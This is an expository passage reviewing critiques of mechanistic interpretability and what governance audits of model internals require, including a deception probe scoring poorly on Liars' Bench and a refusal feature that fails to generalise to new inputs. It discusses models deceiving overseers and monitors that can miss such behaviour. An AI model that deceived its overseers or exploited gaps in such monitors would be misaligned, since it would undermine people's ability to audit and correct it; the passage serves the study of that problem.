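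In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question attempts to explain a model from its units and circuits. They argue that any explanation of terabytes of weights short enough to understand would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite the field's poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers randomised some of its layers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that Chinchilla used for one task, but those units explained its behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

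They prefer to work from the top down, using patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. This approach doesn't by itself solve the problem of transfer. The standard probe that scored 0.12 on Liars' Bench was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions from this top-down research.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, makes the more general objection that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them. If advanced AI is like this, studying its internals won't reveal how it will act in a new environment. A commenter replied that safety needs only coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The reply shows that useful predictions are possible in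 principle. It is less clear that "this model will not deceive us" is as easy to predict as "this program will win", because one undetected exception could make the prediction about deception false.

### What governance researchers ask of audits

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. Experts in the model's field of use, such as medicine, should define what counts as safe. Technical auditors should then find the relevant circuits, check them, and explain them in the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. If developers correct a fault, someone should verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

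The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the requirements. They can't find circuits automatically in large models or translate what they find into an expert's concepts with a measured level of coverage. If an auditor finds no dangerous circuit, a regulator needs a coverage figure to tell whether the model has none or the audit examined only a small part of it.

Explanations also have to remain valid when the inputs change. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature didn't generalise to ordinary web text. A regulator who approved a monitor based on that feature would need it retested for each new kind of use and whenever the developer retrained the model.
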